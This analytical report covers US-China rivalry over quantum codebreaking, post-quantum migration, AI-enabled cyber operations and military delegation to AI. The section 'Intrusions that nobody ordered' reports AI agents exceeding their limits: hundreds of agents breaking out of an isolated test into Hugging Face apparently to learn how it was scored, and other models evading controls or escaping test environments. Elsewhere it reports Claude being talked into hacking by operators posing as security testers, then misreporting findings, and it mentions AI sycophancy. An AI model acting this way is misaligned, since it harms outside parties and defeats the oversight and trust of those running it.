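The largest American machines have about 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), and the best demonstration of error correction, by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra, reached 96 logical qubits. China's Zuchongzhi 3.0 has 105 physical qubits. In May 2026 Chinese scientists also announced a record-setting optical machine, Jiuzhang 4.0, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee on quantum information standardization* (2026). Its predecessors were specialised devices that could not run Shor's algorithm. China's industry is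 growing quickly, and nearly 30 companies were building quantum computers by mid-2026, according to Huber's *China's Quantum Flywheel* (2026). But the cat-qubit design calls for about 19 times as many qubits as the largest American machine has, and no one in either country has publicly shown a machine that could break a code in use.

The first such machine would also open fewer messages than people often imagine, because it would break only one key at a time. It could break about 116 RSA keys a year at 3.14 days each, or about 8,500 elliptic-curve keys at an hour each. Many internet connections use a fresh key for every conversation, so the machine's owner would have to choose targets carefully. A key that signs software or orders would be a better target, because the owner could keep forging signatures with it until the victim replaced it.

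The estimated number of qubits needed for codebreaking has fallen from 20 million to under one million, mostly because of advances in mathematics. Such advances make a rival's progress hard to judge. The United States could use satellites to count Soviet missiles in 1961, but satellite images can't reveal a better algorithm. Export controls on quantum equipment can't prevent a rival from discovering one either.

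### Harvest now, decrypt later

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 22 June, cites the risk that adversaries are storing American data to decrypt later as one reason for changing the government's encryption.

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether data are at risk. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to move to new encryption, and z the years until someone has a codebreaking machine. The data are exposed if:

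x + y > z

Suppose a diplomatic message must stay secret for 15 years, migration takes five years and the machine arrives in nine. Since 15 + 5 is 20, the message fails the test by 11 years. A message sent in 2031, on the last day before migration is complete, should stay secret until 2046, but an enemy who stored it could read it from 2035. Faster migration would protect later messages but not those an enemy has already stored. A message that must stay secret for only a year passes the test, because 1 + 5 is less than 9.

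Old messages can be valuable. In the 1940s the US Army intercepted Soviet intelligence messages and decrypted a small fraction of them, because Soviet clerks had reused keys that were meant to be used only once. The Soviets found out and changed their system, but analysts kept working on the old intercepts, known as Venona. The analysts uncovered the Cambridge Five spy ring in Britain and Soviet spying on the atomic bomb project, and continued to learn about Soviet methods throughout the Cold War.

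### Why the owner would keep quiet

A codebreaking lead lasts only while the victim does not know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that acting on one decrypted message is worth 10 to the owner but has a 20% chance of revealing the quantum computer, and that the secret would otherwise bring another 100 in future. Acting gains 10 but loses an average of 0.2 × 100, or 20, so the owner should wait.

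In a war, acting on one message might be worth 50, well above the expected loss of 20. The lead also loses value as the victim moves to new encryption. Once its remaining value falls below 50, even a use worth 10 justifies the risk. An owner might therefore avoid acting on what it reads for years, then start using less valuable messages as its lead runs out.

Reading a stored message carries almost no risk, because the work happens on the codebreaker's computers. Acting on the message's contents is riskier. Forgery is riskier still, since a false order or software update has to enter the victim's network, where someone may examine it.

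Seeing no sign of the machine is therefore weak evidence that a rival lacks it. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China already has one and, if so, a 90% chance that China would keep it hidden for a year. After a year with no sign of it, the analyst should still put the chance that China has one at about 9%.

Britain faced this problem after it began reading Germany's Enigma messages in 1940. It used them heavily but disguised the source. Before attacking supply ships in the Mediterranean, for example, the British often sent an aircraft over them so that the crews would report being spotted from the air. In the example above, a cover story that cuts the chance of exposure from 20% to 5% reduces the expected loss to 5, which makes acting worthwhile. German investigators concluded more than once that Enigma was safe. Even so, Britain lost access to Atlantic U-boat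 messages for most of 1942 when the German navy added a fourth rotor to its machines. Britain kept its success secret for decades after the war, partly because other countries were using similar machines.

An earlier British government was less careful. In 1927 it read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviets then switched to a system the British could not break.

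### Can an intelligence service use what it reads?

Lindsay argues that the machine would give its owner much less power than it seems to offer. Intelligence officers would still have to obtain the right messages, work out what they meant and get them to someone who could act in time. Few organisations do all of this well. In 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but those messages did not reveal that a fleet was on its way to Pearl Harbor.

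Lindsay also called the threat a self-denying prophecy, because the more people believe in it, the harder they work to prevent it. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through." That fear helped persuade Britain to build the air defences that defeated the German air force in 1940. Lindsay expected new encryption to be in place well before anyone built a quantum codebreaking machine. He doubted that a government could build one in secret, as Britain had built its earlier codebreaking machines, because so much research now happens in companies and universities.

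Lindsay quotes a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, who took the opposite view. He thought a country might keep such a machine secret for several years, while others failed to realise that their weapons systems, financial transactions and stored messages were exposed.

Lindsay's timetable is out of date. He worked from the estimate of 20 million qubits and called any forecast of less than ten years too optimistic. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that by 2025, Quantinuum was aiming for a fully error-corrected machine in 2029 and IBM for 100,000 qubits by 2033. Company targets are partly advertising, but the US government's budget office also believes that today's encryption could become vulnerable within a decade.

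There is also less reason than before to expect open warning. Babbush and colleagues published the computing resources their attack on elliptic curves would need but withheld the design, because they feared that criminals or hostile states would use it. They supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an independent team published a design with similar requirements in June 2026. This partly supports Lindsay, since it shows how hard it is to keep a monopoly on such ideas. But Google had already disclosed that a more efficient attack existed and roughly what resources it needed, and a government that found one could keep both facts secret.

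His argument about organisations is stronger. A machine that can break only a few hundred or a few thousand keys a year makes the choice of targets more important, and that choice depends on ordinary intelligence work.

### What AI adds

AI could help to build the machine and to use it, but the evidence that it can help with building is much stronger. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers have used AI to speed up the search for better error-correcting codes. In 2024, Google presented AlphaQubit, a neural network that identified errors in data from one of Google's quantum chips more accurately than earlier methods. It was then too slow to keep up with a running machine.

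AI agents have also written out Shor's attacks on RSA-2048 and a common elliptic curve in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, 2026). This makes mistakes in an attack's design easier to catch. But the agents verified attacks that people had already invented, which does not show that AI can find ones that need fewer computing resources.

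An intelligence service could plausibly use AI to sort stolen data, but there is no public evidence that any has combined this with quantum codebreaking. Language models can translate and summarise large numbers of documents, which would ease one of the bottlenecks that Lindsay describes. They could help less before decryption, when an analyst can see a message's sender, time and length but not its content. AI might also find a weakness in the new encryption meant to replace RSA. That would provide a codebreaking lead without a quantum computer, but it is also speculative.

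### Replacing the encryption

Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that neither ordinary nor quantum computers are known to solve quickly. One family of these problems hides a secret in a large set of equations and adds a small error to each. A computer could easily solve the equations without the errors, but every known method takes far too long once they are added. The new encryption runs on ordinary computers, so a country can install it without having a quantum computer.

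Better encryption is almost purely defensive. It protects a country's messages but doesn't help it read anyone else's, so a rival has little reason to respond with a threat. It also makes winning the race less valuable. With the earlier illustrative numbers for the race model, if better encryption cuts the value of coming first from 100 to 40, the first-mover gain, r, falls from 16 to 4. Racing may still be worthwhile if the shared risk is close to zero, but the smaller gain no longer justifies as much effort. Better encryption isn't entirely harmless, because secure messages can also hide preparations for an attack.

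Quantum computers are much harder to interpret, because a machine built to study chemistry can also run Shor's algorithm. On the day Trump ordered the move to new encryption, he signed a second order for a national effort to build a useful quantum computer, as Kelley reported in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* (2026). Chinese officials can take the encryption order at face value, but they have reason to worry about the quantum computing order, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA paid for research into a quantum computer for codebreaking.

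The US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. FIPS 203 is for agreeing on shared keys, and FIPS 204 and 205 are for signatures. Under the 2026 order, federal agencies must use the new methods to set up keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and to sign data in them by the end of 2031. It makes sense to change the keys first because an enemy can store a message now and read it later with a future machine, but can't use that machine to forge a signature today.

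The budget office gave agencies until 22 October 2026 to submit migration plans and until 2035 to finish the remaining systems, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. Its instructions don't cover national security systems. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, said 2031 was "too late. Way too late" because enemies were already collecting data.

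China appears to be several years behind on standards. In March 2026, Reuters reported that it was likely to develop national post-quantum standards within three years, according to Global Times' *China’s homegrown Origin Wukong’ superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities*. In August, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a consortium led by state-owned China Telecom launched PQMagic, an open-source project to develop Chinese algorithms for power grids, banks and telecommunications, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026). On 20 November, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft on the use of cryptography in critical infrastructure, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The draft concerns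 cryptography in general and is not a post-quantum deadline.

Some Chinese systems may already be protected, even though the country's standards are late. Origin Quantum, a Chinese company, added post-quantum protection to its own quantum computer in April 2024, and secret networks may have changed earlier. But if the rest of the country waits for the standards, more of its messages will remain open to harvesting, and American intelligence would gain more from an early codebreaking machine than Chinese intelligence would.

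The new encryption could also fail. In 2022, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for the American standards, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*. One safeguard is to combine old and new methods so that an attacker has to break both. Another is to keep testing the mathematics in public. In August 2026, China Telecom and two universities set a record by solving two test problems from the family that underlies FIPS 203, according to Anhui News' *Chinese Team Breaks International Record in Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Such test problems are smaller than the ones used in real encryption, and they help designers decide how large the real ones should be.

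### Does reading a rival's messages calm or alarm?

Codebreaking can reassure a government that its rival is not planning an attack. In the earlier coordination game, a state needed to be at least 64% sure its rival would hold back before holding back itself. A government that was only 60% sure might become 90% sure after reading its rival's internal messages, and could then safely slow down.

Codebreaking can also help governments reach an agreement, though not necessarily a fair one. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers learned that Japan would accept six battleships for every ten American ones if it had to. American negotiators held out for that ratio, and Japan accepted it. The treaty restrained a naval race for more than a decade. But in 1931 the head of the codebreaking team, Herbert Yardley, published the story, and many Japanese felt cheated.

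Reading a rival's secret messages can also cause alarm. Armed forces write plans for wars that their governments do not intend to start, and a plan for blockading Taiwan or striking Chinese ports would look frightening without the discussion around it. A government that finds reassuring messages cannot easily share them with its allies or its public without revealing how it got them.

A secret lead in codebreaking gives no reassurance to the country whose messages may be open to its rival. That country has to consider that the rival knows its plans and could forge its orders. A government can be reassured by its rival's messages only if it can really read them, but both governments can fear a codebreaking machine before either has built one. American analysts have warned of a "quantum gap" with China, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, much as their predecessors warned of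 a missile gap that turned out to favour the United States.

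## What could a lead in AI-driven cyber operations buy, and why use it before a war?

A state that wants to shut down a rival's power grid during a war usually has to get inside the grid's computers months earlier, so it has a reason to use a lead in cyber operations in peacetime. The owner of a codebreaking machine, by contrast, can store a rival's messages and wait.

### From a flaw to a blackout

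On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They had begun that spring by tricking power company employees into opening infected documents. Over the following months they stole passwords, moved from office computers to the ones that controlled the grid, and learned how the equipment worked. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

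Most large operations go through similar stages, and AI helps with some more than others:

| Stage | What the attacker does | How far AI had sped it up by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding flaws** | Looks for mistakes in software that could let an outsider in | A great deal, even in well-protected software |
| **Entry** | Takes control of a first computer | Clearly, against weakly protected targets |
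| **Spreading** | Moves to other computers, collecting passwords | A great deal in simulations without defenders |
| **Holding access** | Leaves a hidden way back in and avoids notice | Little public evidence for long periods |
| **Effect** | Copies data, or disrupts and damages systems | Clearly for sorting stolen data; little real-world evidence for damage |

The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and has had no days to fix.

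### What AI can do so far

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed three of ten attempts at a second simulation, which focuses on industrial equipment.

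These networks are easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender. An attacker would complete all of them unnoticed 19% of the time. If better technique cut the chance of an alert to 1% a step, the success rate would rise to 72%. AISI's results show that AI can plan and carry out a long attack, but not how often it could avoid detection.

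AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solve nearly all of them, so the tests are too short to show where the newest models would start to fail.

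In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating for cyber danger, "Critical," for the first time. A model earns this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke through a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

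OpenAI rated its own product, and a dramatic rating can be good advertising. But the rating also required the company to strengthen its safeguards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to do so. The published tests are strong evidence of Astra's ability to find flaws and break into individual computers. They don't show whether it could stay hidden in a defended network for a year.

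Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes per four-hour job, one person could supervise 24 jobs at once. But Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

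Security researchers questioned the report because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let outsiders check its account or search their own networks for the same group. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, that few of the intrusions worked and that the attackers mostly used ordinary tools. Anthropic first said Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved. Anthropic could see how its own model was used, so its account of what the AI did is more convincing than its claim that the Chinese state was behind the attacks.

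### How far behind is China?

If Anthropic is right, a Chinese group benefited from AI that China had not yet matched. But Anthropic found the operation and banned the accounts. A government preparing for war could not rely on access to its rival's models, so the abilities of China's own models still matter.

Chinese models trail by less in cyber tasks than they used to. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, performed like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. The Chinese models were also cheaper to use. An attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with the American models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro didn't get as far.

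Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the American leaders. It completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws. Kimi K3 turned none of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, the most serious result, while the best American models did so with an average of 20.

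A month later, another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the same test, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic ran this comparison and has an interest in warning about powerful models that anyone can download. But Mythos Preview was four months older than GLM-5.3, which matches the lag of about four months that CAISI's parent agency estimated for the Chinese model. The leading American models had meanwhile improved. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

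Public tests of Chinese AI models may become a worse guide to what the Chinese state can use. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have weakened the offensive skills of their newest models, and that Alibaba no longer lets people download the full version of its latest one. China's commerce ministry has also proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. These steps make it harder for criminals to misuse Chinese models, but they leave American analysts less able to judge what China has kept for itself.

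### Why each side gains by moving early

A state can use a lead of only four months to break into networks that its rival would otherwise have kept closed, and the access can last for years after the rival has caught up.

A state loses this access when the defender finds the intruder, fixes the flaw or replaces the computer. Suppose a state wants to keep access to 20 of its rival's power companies but loses 5% of them each month. It must break into one more company a month to stay at 20. If the rival's defences improve and the monthly loss rises to 20%, it must break into four a month. Better defence could persuade the state to give up, but until then the rival will find more intrusions than before.

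Unused flaws can also lose their value. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and found that they stayed secret for almost seven years on average, so an intelligence service could save them for later. Saving them is harder when AI can find large numbers of flaws in a few weeks, because a rival or the software's maker may find the same ones. A government that expects to lose a flaw soon has a reason to use it now to gain access that will last after the flaw is fixed.

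The country that is behind also has a reason to hurry, because it can expect the leader to use better AI to close gaps in the leader's own networks, making them harder to enter later. Waiting doesn't make either country safer, because a country that holds back gives up its own access without removing its rival's. As in the race model, each therefore does better by moving early, even if both would prefer that neither did.

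Cyberattacks can be useful in war without being decisive. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including some that Ukraine's armed forces relied on for communication. The United States and its allies blamed Russia. Ukraine's army kept fighting despite the loss. In a war over Taiwan, similar attacks on ports, railways and telephone networks could delay American forces during the first days.

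### Two accusations

The United States says that China has already gained hidden access to American networks to prepare for such a war. In May 2023, Microsoft reported that a Chinese hacking group it called Volt Typhoon was in the networks of essential services on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, has air and naval bases that the United States would probably use in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. They concluded that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access in peacetime, so that China could disrupt those services in a crisis or war.

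China denied it. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had blamed China to get bigger budgets. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting the previous December, Chinese officials had privately linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American officials there took this as an indirect admission.

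In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security made a similar accusation, saying that the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which produces the country's official time. Telephone networks, banks, power grids and space launches all depend on accurate time. The ministry said the Americans first took data from employees' phones in 2022, then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers in 2023. It said they later used 42 hacking tools and tried to set up access to a precision timing system. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the claim, and American officials accused China of hacking the United States in response.

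More public evidence supports the American accusation, because security companies and several governments reported the same activity. But China's account is plausible, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into Chinese networks before. Chinese and American officials can each believe they are responding to something the other has already done.

### Spying or preparing to attack?

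A spy who wants to read a power company's files and a soldier who wants to shut the company down both need to break into its network, collect passwords and stay hidden. If the company finds an intruder at this stage, it may not be able to tell which of the two it is. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argued that states also break into each other's networks for defence, to learn what attacks a rival is preparing. The rival cannot see that motive and may conclude that an attack is coming.

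The choice of target gives some evidence of whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks 20% of Chinese intrusions are preparations for attack and the rest are spying. If spies and attackers are equally likely to enter a defence ministry, finding an intruder there does not change this estimate. A water company, however, has few secrets worth stealing. If attackers are ten times as likely as spies to enter a water company, finding an intruder there raises the probability of attack preparations from 20% to 71%. This helps explain why Volt Typhoon alarmed Washington more than ordinary spying does. The official could still be wrong, and even a correct judgment might not stay correct, because a government can later order its spies to use the same access for an attack.

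In Jervis's terms, attack and defence look alike in cyber operations, so a state can't easily protect itself in a way that reassures its rival. An army usually has to move troops before invading, and satellites can see them, but software already inside a network can act within seconds and without warning. The danger would be greatest if the victim found an intruder near its nuclear command systems.

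The suspicion now extends to AI models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, and that ordinary tests might miss differences in their security. It compared them to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone companies installed because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to pay to remove it. If American officials come to see every Chinese model as a possible source of hidden access, a Chinese company could alarm them just by selling a popular product.

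### Finding the flaws first

Defenders also use AI to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Both companies were describing their own products, and the counts do not show how many of the flaws attackers could have used.

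Fixing software flaws has an unusual advantage for a country that wants to avoid an arms race. The United States and China use much of the same software, so when an American engineer fixes a flaw in a popular browser, Chinese users become safer too, and both countries' intelligence services lose a way to break in.

But the repairs have to be nearly complete before they keep out a determined attacker. Suppose the attacker knows ten separate ways into a network. If the defender has a 50% chance of closing each one, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one open. If the defender's chance of closing each one rises to 90%, the attacker's chance is still 65%. If it rises to 99%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%.

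Fixes also take time to reach everyone who needs them. Some power and water equipment runs for years without an update, and a published fix can help attackers work out what was wrong. Kumari reported that Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack in eight hours. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40.

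AI could therefore favour attackers for the next few years, while old flaws are easy to find and many systems remain unrepaired. It could then favour defenders, as new software is checked before release. Large companies that update quickly would benefit sooner than small water companies. But a government that expects its rival's networks to become much safer has more reason to enter them now.

### Do cyber attacks coerce or escalate?

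Many political scientists think governments exaggerate what cyber operations can achieve. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness studied cyber operations between rival states and found that few of the operations won concessions. One problem is that a threat works best if the victim believes it. A country can show off a missile without losing it, but if it shows a rival that it has access to the rival's power grid, the rival can cut off that access.

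In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argued that attackers also must trade off speed, strong effects and control. If they hurry or try to do more damage, they are more likely to be caught or to cause unintended harm. Russia's cyber operations against Ukraine after 2014 gave it little lasting benefit. AI might ease the trade-off by doing careful preparation faster, but it could also make control harder if the software makes mistakes or exceeds its limits.

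Some evidence also suggests that people respond calmly to cyber attacks. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support retaliation for a cyber attack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. The United States and China have accused each other of hacking for years without coming close to war over it.

Given this record, a single intrusion discovered in peacetime is unlikely to start a war. The record is weaker evidence about a crisis in which officials expect fighting within days and find their rival inside the networks that run their railways and power grid. Neither country has used its pre-positioned access to attack the other on a large scale, so nobody knows how the victim would react. Cyber threats are weak because the other side can remove the access once it finds it, and the same risk could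 tempt a government to use its access early in such a crisis.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Incidents at American AI companies in 2026 showed that an intrusion can happen without anyone deciding to carry it out. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test that was supposed to be isolated. METR, a research organisation that investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to Ding and Anderson, Anthropic also reported that its models had evaded controls and attacked outside websites. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, broke out of an AISI test environment but did not try to enter other companies' websites.

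OpenAI later built a test to see whether its models would repeat this behaviour. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to enter the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is an improvement, but a test based on one known incident may not reveal other ways agents could exceed their limits.

Suppose that American AI agents had entered a Chinese power company instead. Chinese investigators would see hundreds of skilled intruders working together from American computers, using technology that few organisations possess. They would also know that the company behind the agents worked with the US government. If Washington said that the agents had broken in only to get a better test score, the explanation would be true but sound like a poor excuse.

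Something similar happened in February 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Intruders broke into American military computers, sometimes through an internet provider in the Gulf, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators instead traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli hacker who had helped them. The Americans had several weeks to find this out. AI agents working in large numbers could enter many more systems in that time, and might still be active while the two governments argued about who had sent them.

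The AI incident channel could at least help Washington explain quickly. But Beijing would have to consider that a government could give the same explanation to hide a deliberate attack, and the real incidents of 2026 have made that explanation easier to believe. So an honest explanation may not convince Beijing unless the company also gives Chinese investigators records they can check, and those records could reveal how its most advanced models work.

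## Why would a military hand decisions to machines, and what happens when both sides do?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. A military might give software similar freedom on purpose, because a commander who waits for a person to check every decision could lose to one who doesn't. If two rival militaries both do this, they could start shooting before an officer on either side understands why.

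### From sensing to acting

An attack on a moving target has three steps. Sensors find something, someone decides what it is and what to do about it, and a weapon acts. American officers call this sequence the kill chain.

AI has shortened the first step the most, because software can compare radar tracks, video and radio signals faster than a large team of analysts. In a 2024 study, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that an American army corps with AI tools needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The last step has changed less, because a missile still has to fly to its target.

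Suppose a warship takes six minutes to detect and identify an approaching aircraft, three minutes to decide and one minute to fire. If AI cuts the first step to one minute, the captain can take eight minutes to decide instead of three, or fire five minutes sooner. The choice will depend on how fast the captain expects the other side to be.

Software can play three roles in the decision:

| Role of the software | What people do | Example |
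|---|---|---|
| **Advises** | Approve each action before it happens | A program marks likely tanks in drone video, and an officer picks which to attack |
| **Acts unless stopped** | Watch, and step in if something looks wrong | A Patriot air defence battery in automatic mode |
| **Acts alone** | Decide beforehand where and when to switch it on | The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected a submarine |

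Time pressure reduces these differences. An officer who must approve 60 targets an hour has one minute for each, and a crew with ten seconds to object will usually let the software go ahead. A government can truthfully say that a person approves every attack even if nobody has time to check one properly.

### What the two militaries are building

In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a single attack. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.

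Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told commanders in a memo that "speed wins", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning software that doesn't quite do what its users intend. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot.

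China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to change from "informationised", in which networks link sensors and weapons, to "intelligentised", in which AI helps run the fight. According to Kania (2025), Chinese strategists see AI in command as a chance to challenge the military dominance of the United States and its allies. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes a debate in which PLA writers expected AI and officers to share command, each compensating for the other's weaknesses. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and the American think tank FPRI (2025) argues that it is using AI war games and planning tools to make up for its officers' lack of combat experience.

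CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many asked for software that combines data or supports decisions, partly to speed up decision-making. An automated "command brain" is much further off. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, the obstacles include political risk, unreliable software and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people.

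The PLA also worries in public about losing control. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, ran 967 articles about AI in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025, according to a count in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the newspaper increasingly insisted that a human must have the last word. The South China Morning Post reported that one article warned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI to agree with its user. A commander who already favours a plan could get an assessment that supports it and ignores the alternatives. The Communist Party has another reason for caution because it closely guards its control of the army and would not want software to weaken that control.

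These sources show both militaries seeking software that advises, but not how much authority either would give it in a war. Bresnick (2024) noted in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that it is hard to establish where each military stands. In 2024 the two countries' presidents agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover other weapons. A Chinese officer who reads Hegseth's memo and an American officer who reads the PLA's procurement list could each conclude that their own military needs to hurry.

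### Delegation as a game

In a hypothetical example, two navies each choose whether an officer must review every decision to fire. Each navy's position is worth 50 if both keep human review. If fighting breaks out and only one has delegated the decision to machines, that navy acts faster and gains 30, while the other loses 30. Delegation also creates a risk of firing at the wrong target and setting off a wider war. That risk lowers the value of each navy's position by 10 if only one delegates and by 25 if both do.

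The gain from speed matters only if there is a fight, so a navy's expected payoff depends on how likely it thinks one is:

| | Fighting is certain | Fighting has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep human review** | 50 | 50 |
| **It delegates alone** | 70 | 43 |
| **It keeps review alone** | 10 | 37 |
| **Both delegate** | 25 | 25 |

When fighting is certain, the choice of whether to delegate decisions to machines is a prisoner's dilemma. By delegating, a navy gets a payoff of 70 instead of 50 if its rival keeps human review, and 25 instead of 10 if its rival also delegates. Both navies therefore delegate and get 25 each, although each would have gotten 50 if both had kept human review.

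If the chance of fighting is only 10%, the expected gain from speed falls from 30 to 3, while the risk of a mistake stays the same. Each navy then does better to keep its officers in charge, whatever the other does. With these numbers, a navy does better to delegate once the chance of fighting passes 33% if its rival has kept human review, or 50% if its rival has delegated. The same two navies could therefore keep human review through years of peace and both drop it at the height of a crisis.

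Each side has to write the software and train its crews before that week, and the other will notice. But the other can't see whether the software is in control, because from a distance a ship whose officer approves each shot looks the same as one that fires by itself. A cautious commander will assume that the software is in control, which makes fighting seem more likely and delegation more attractive.

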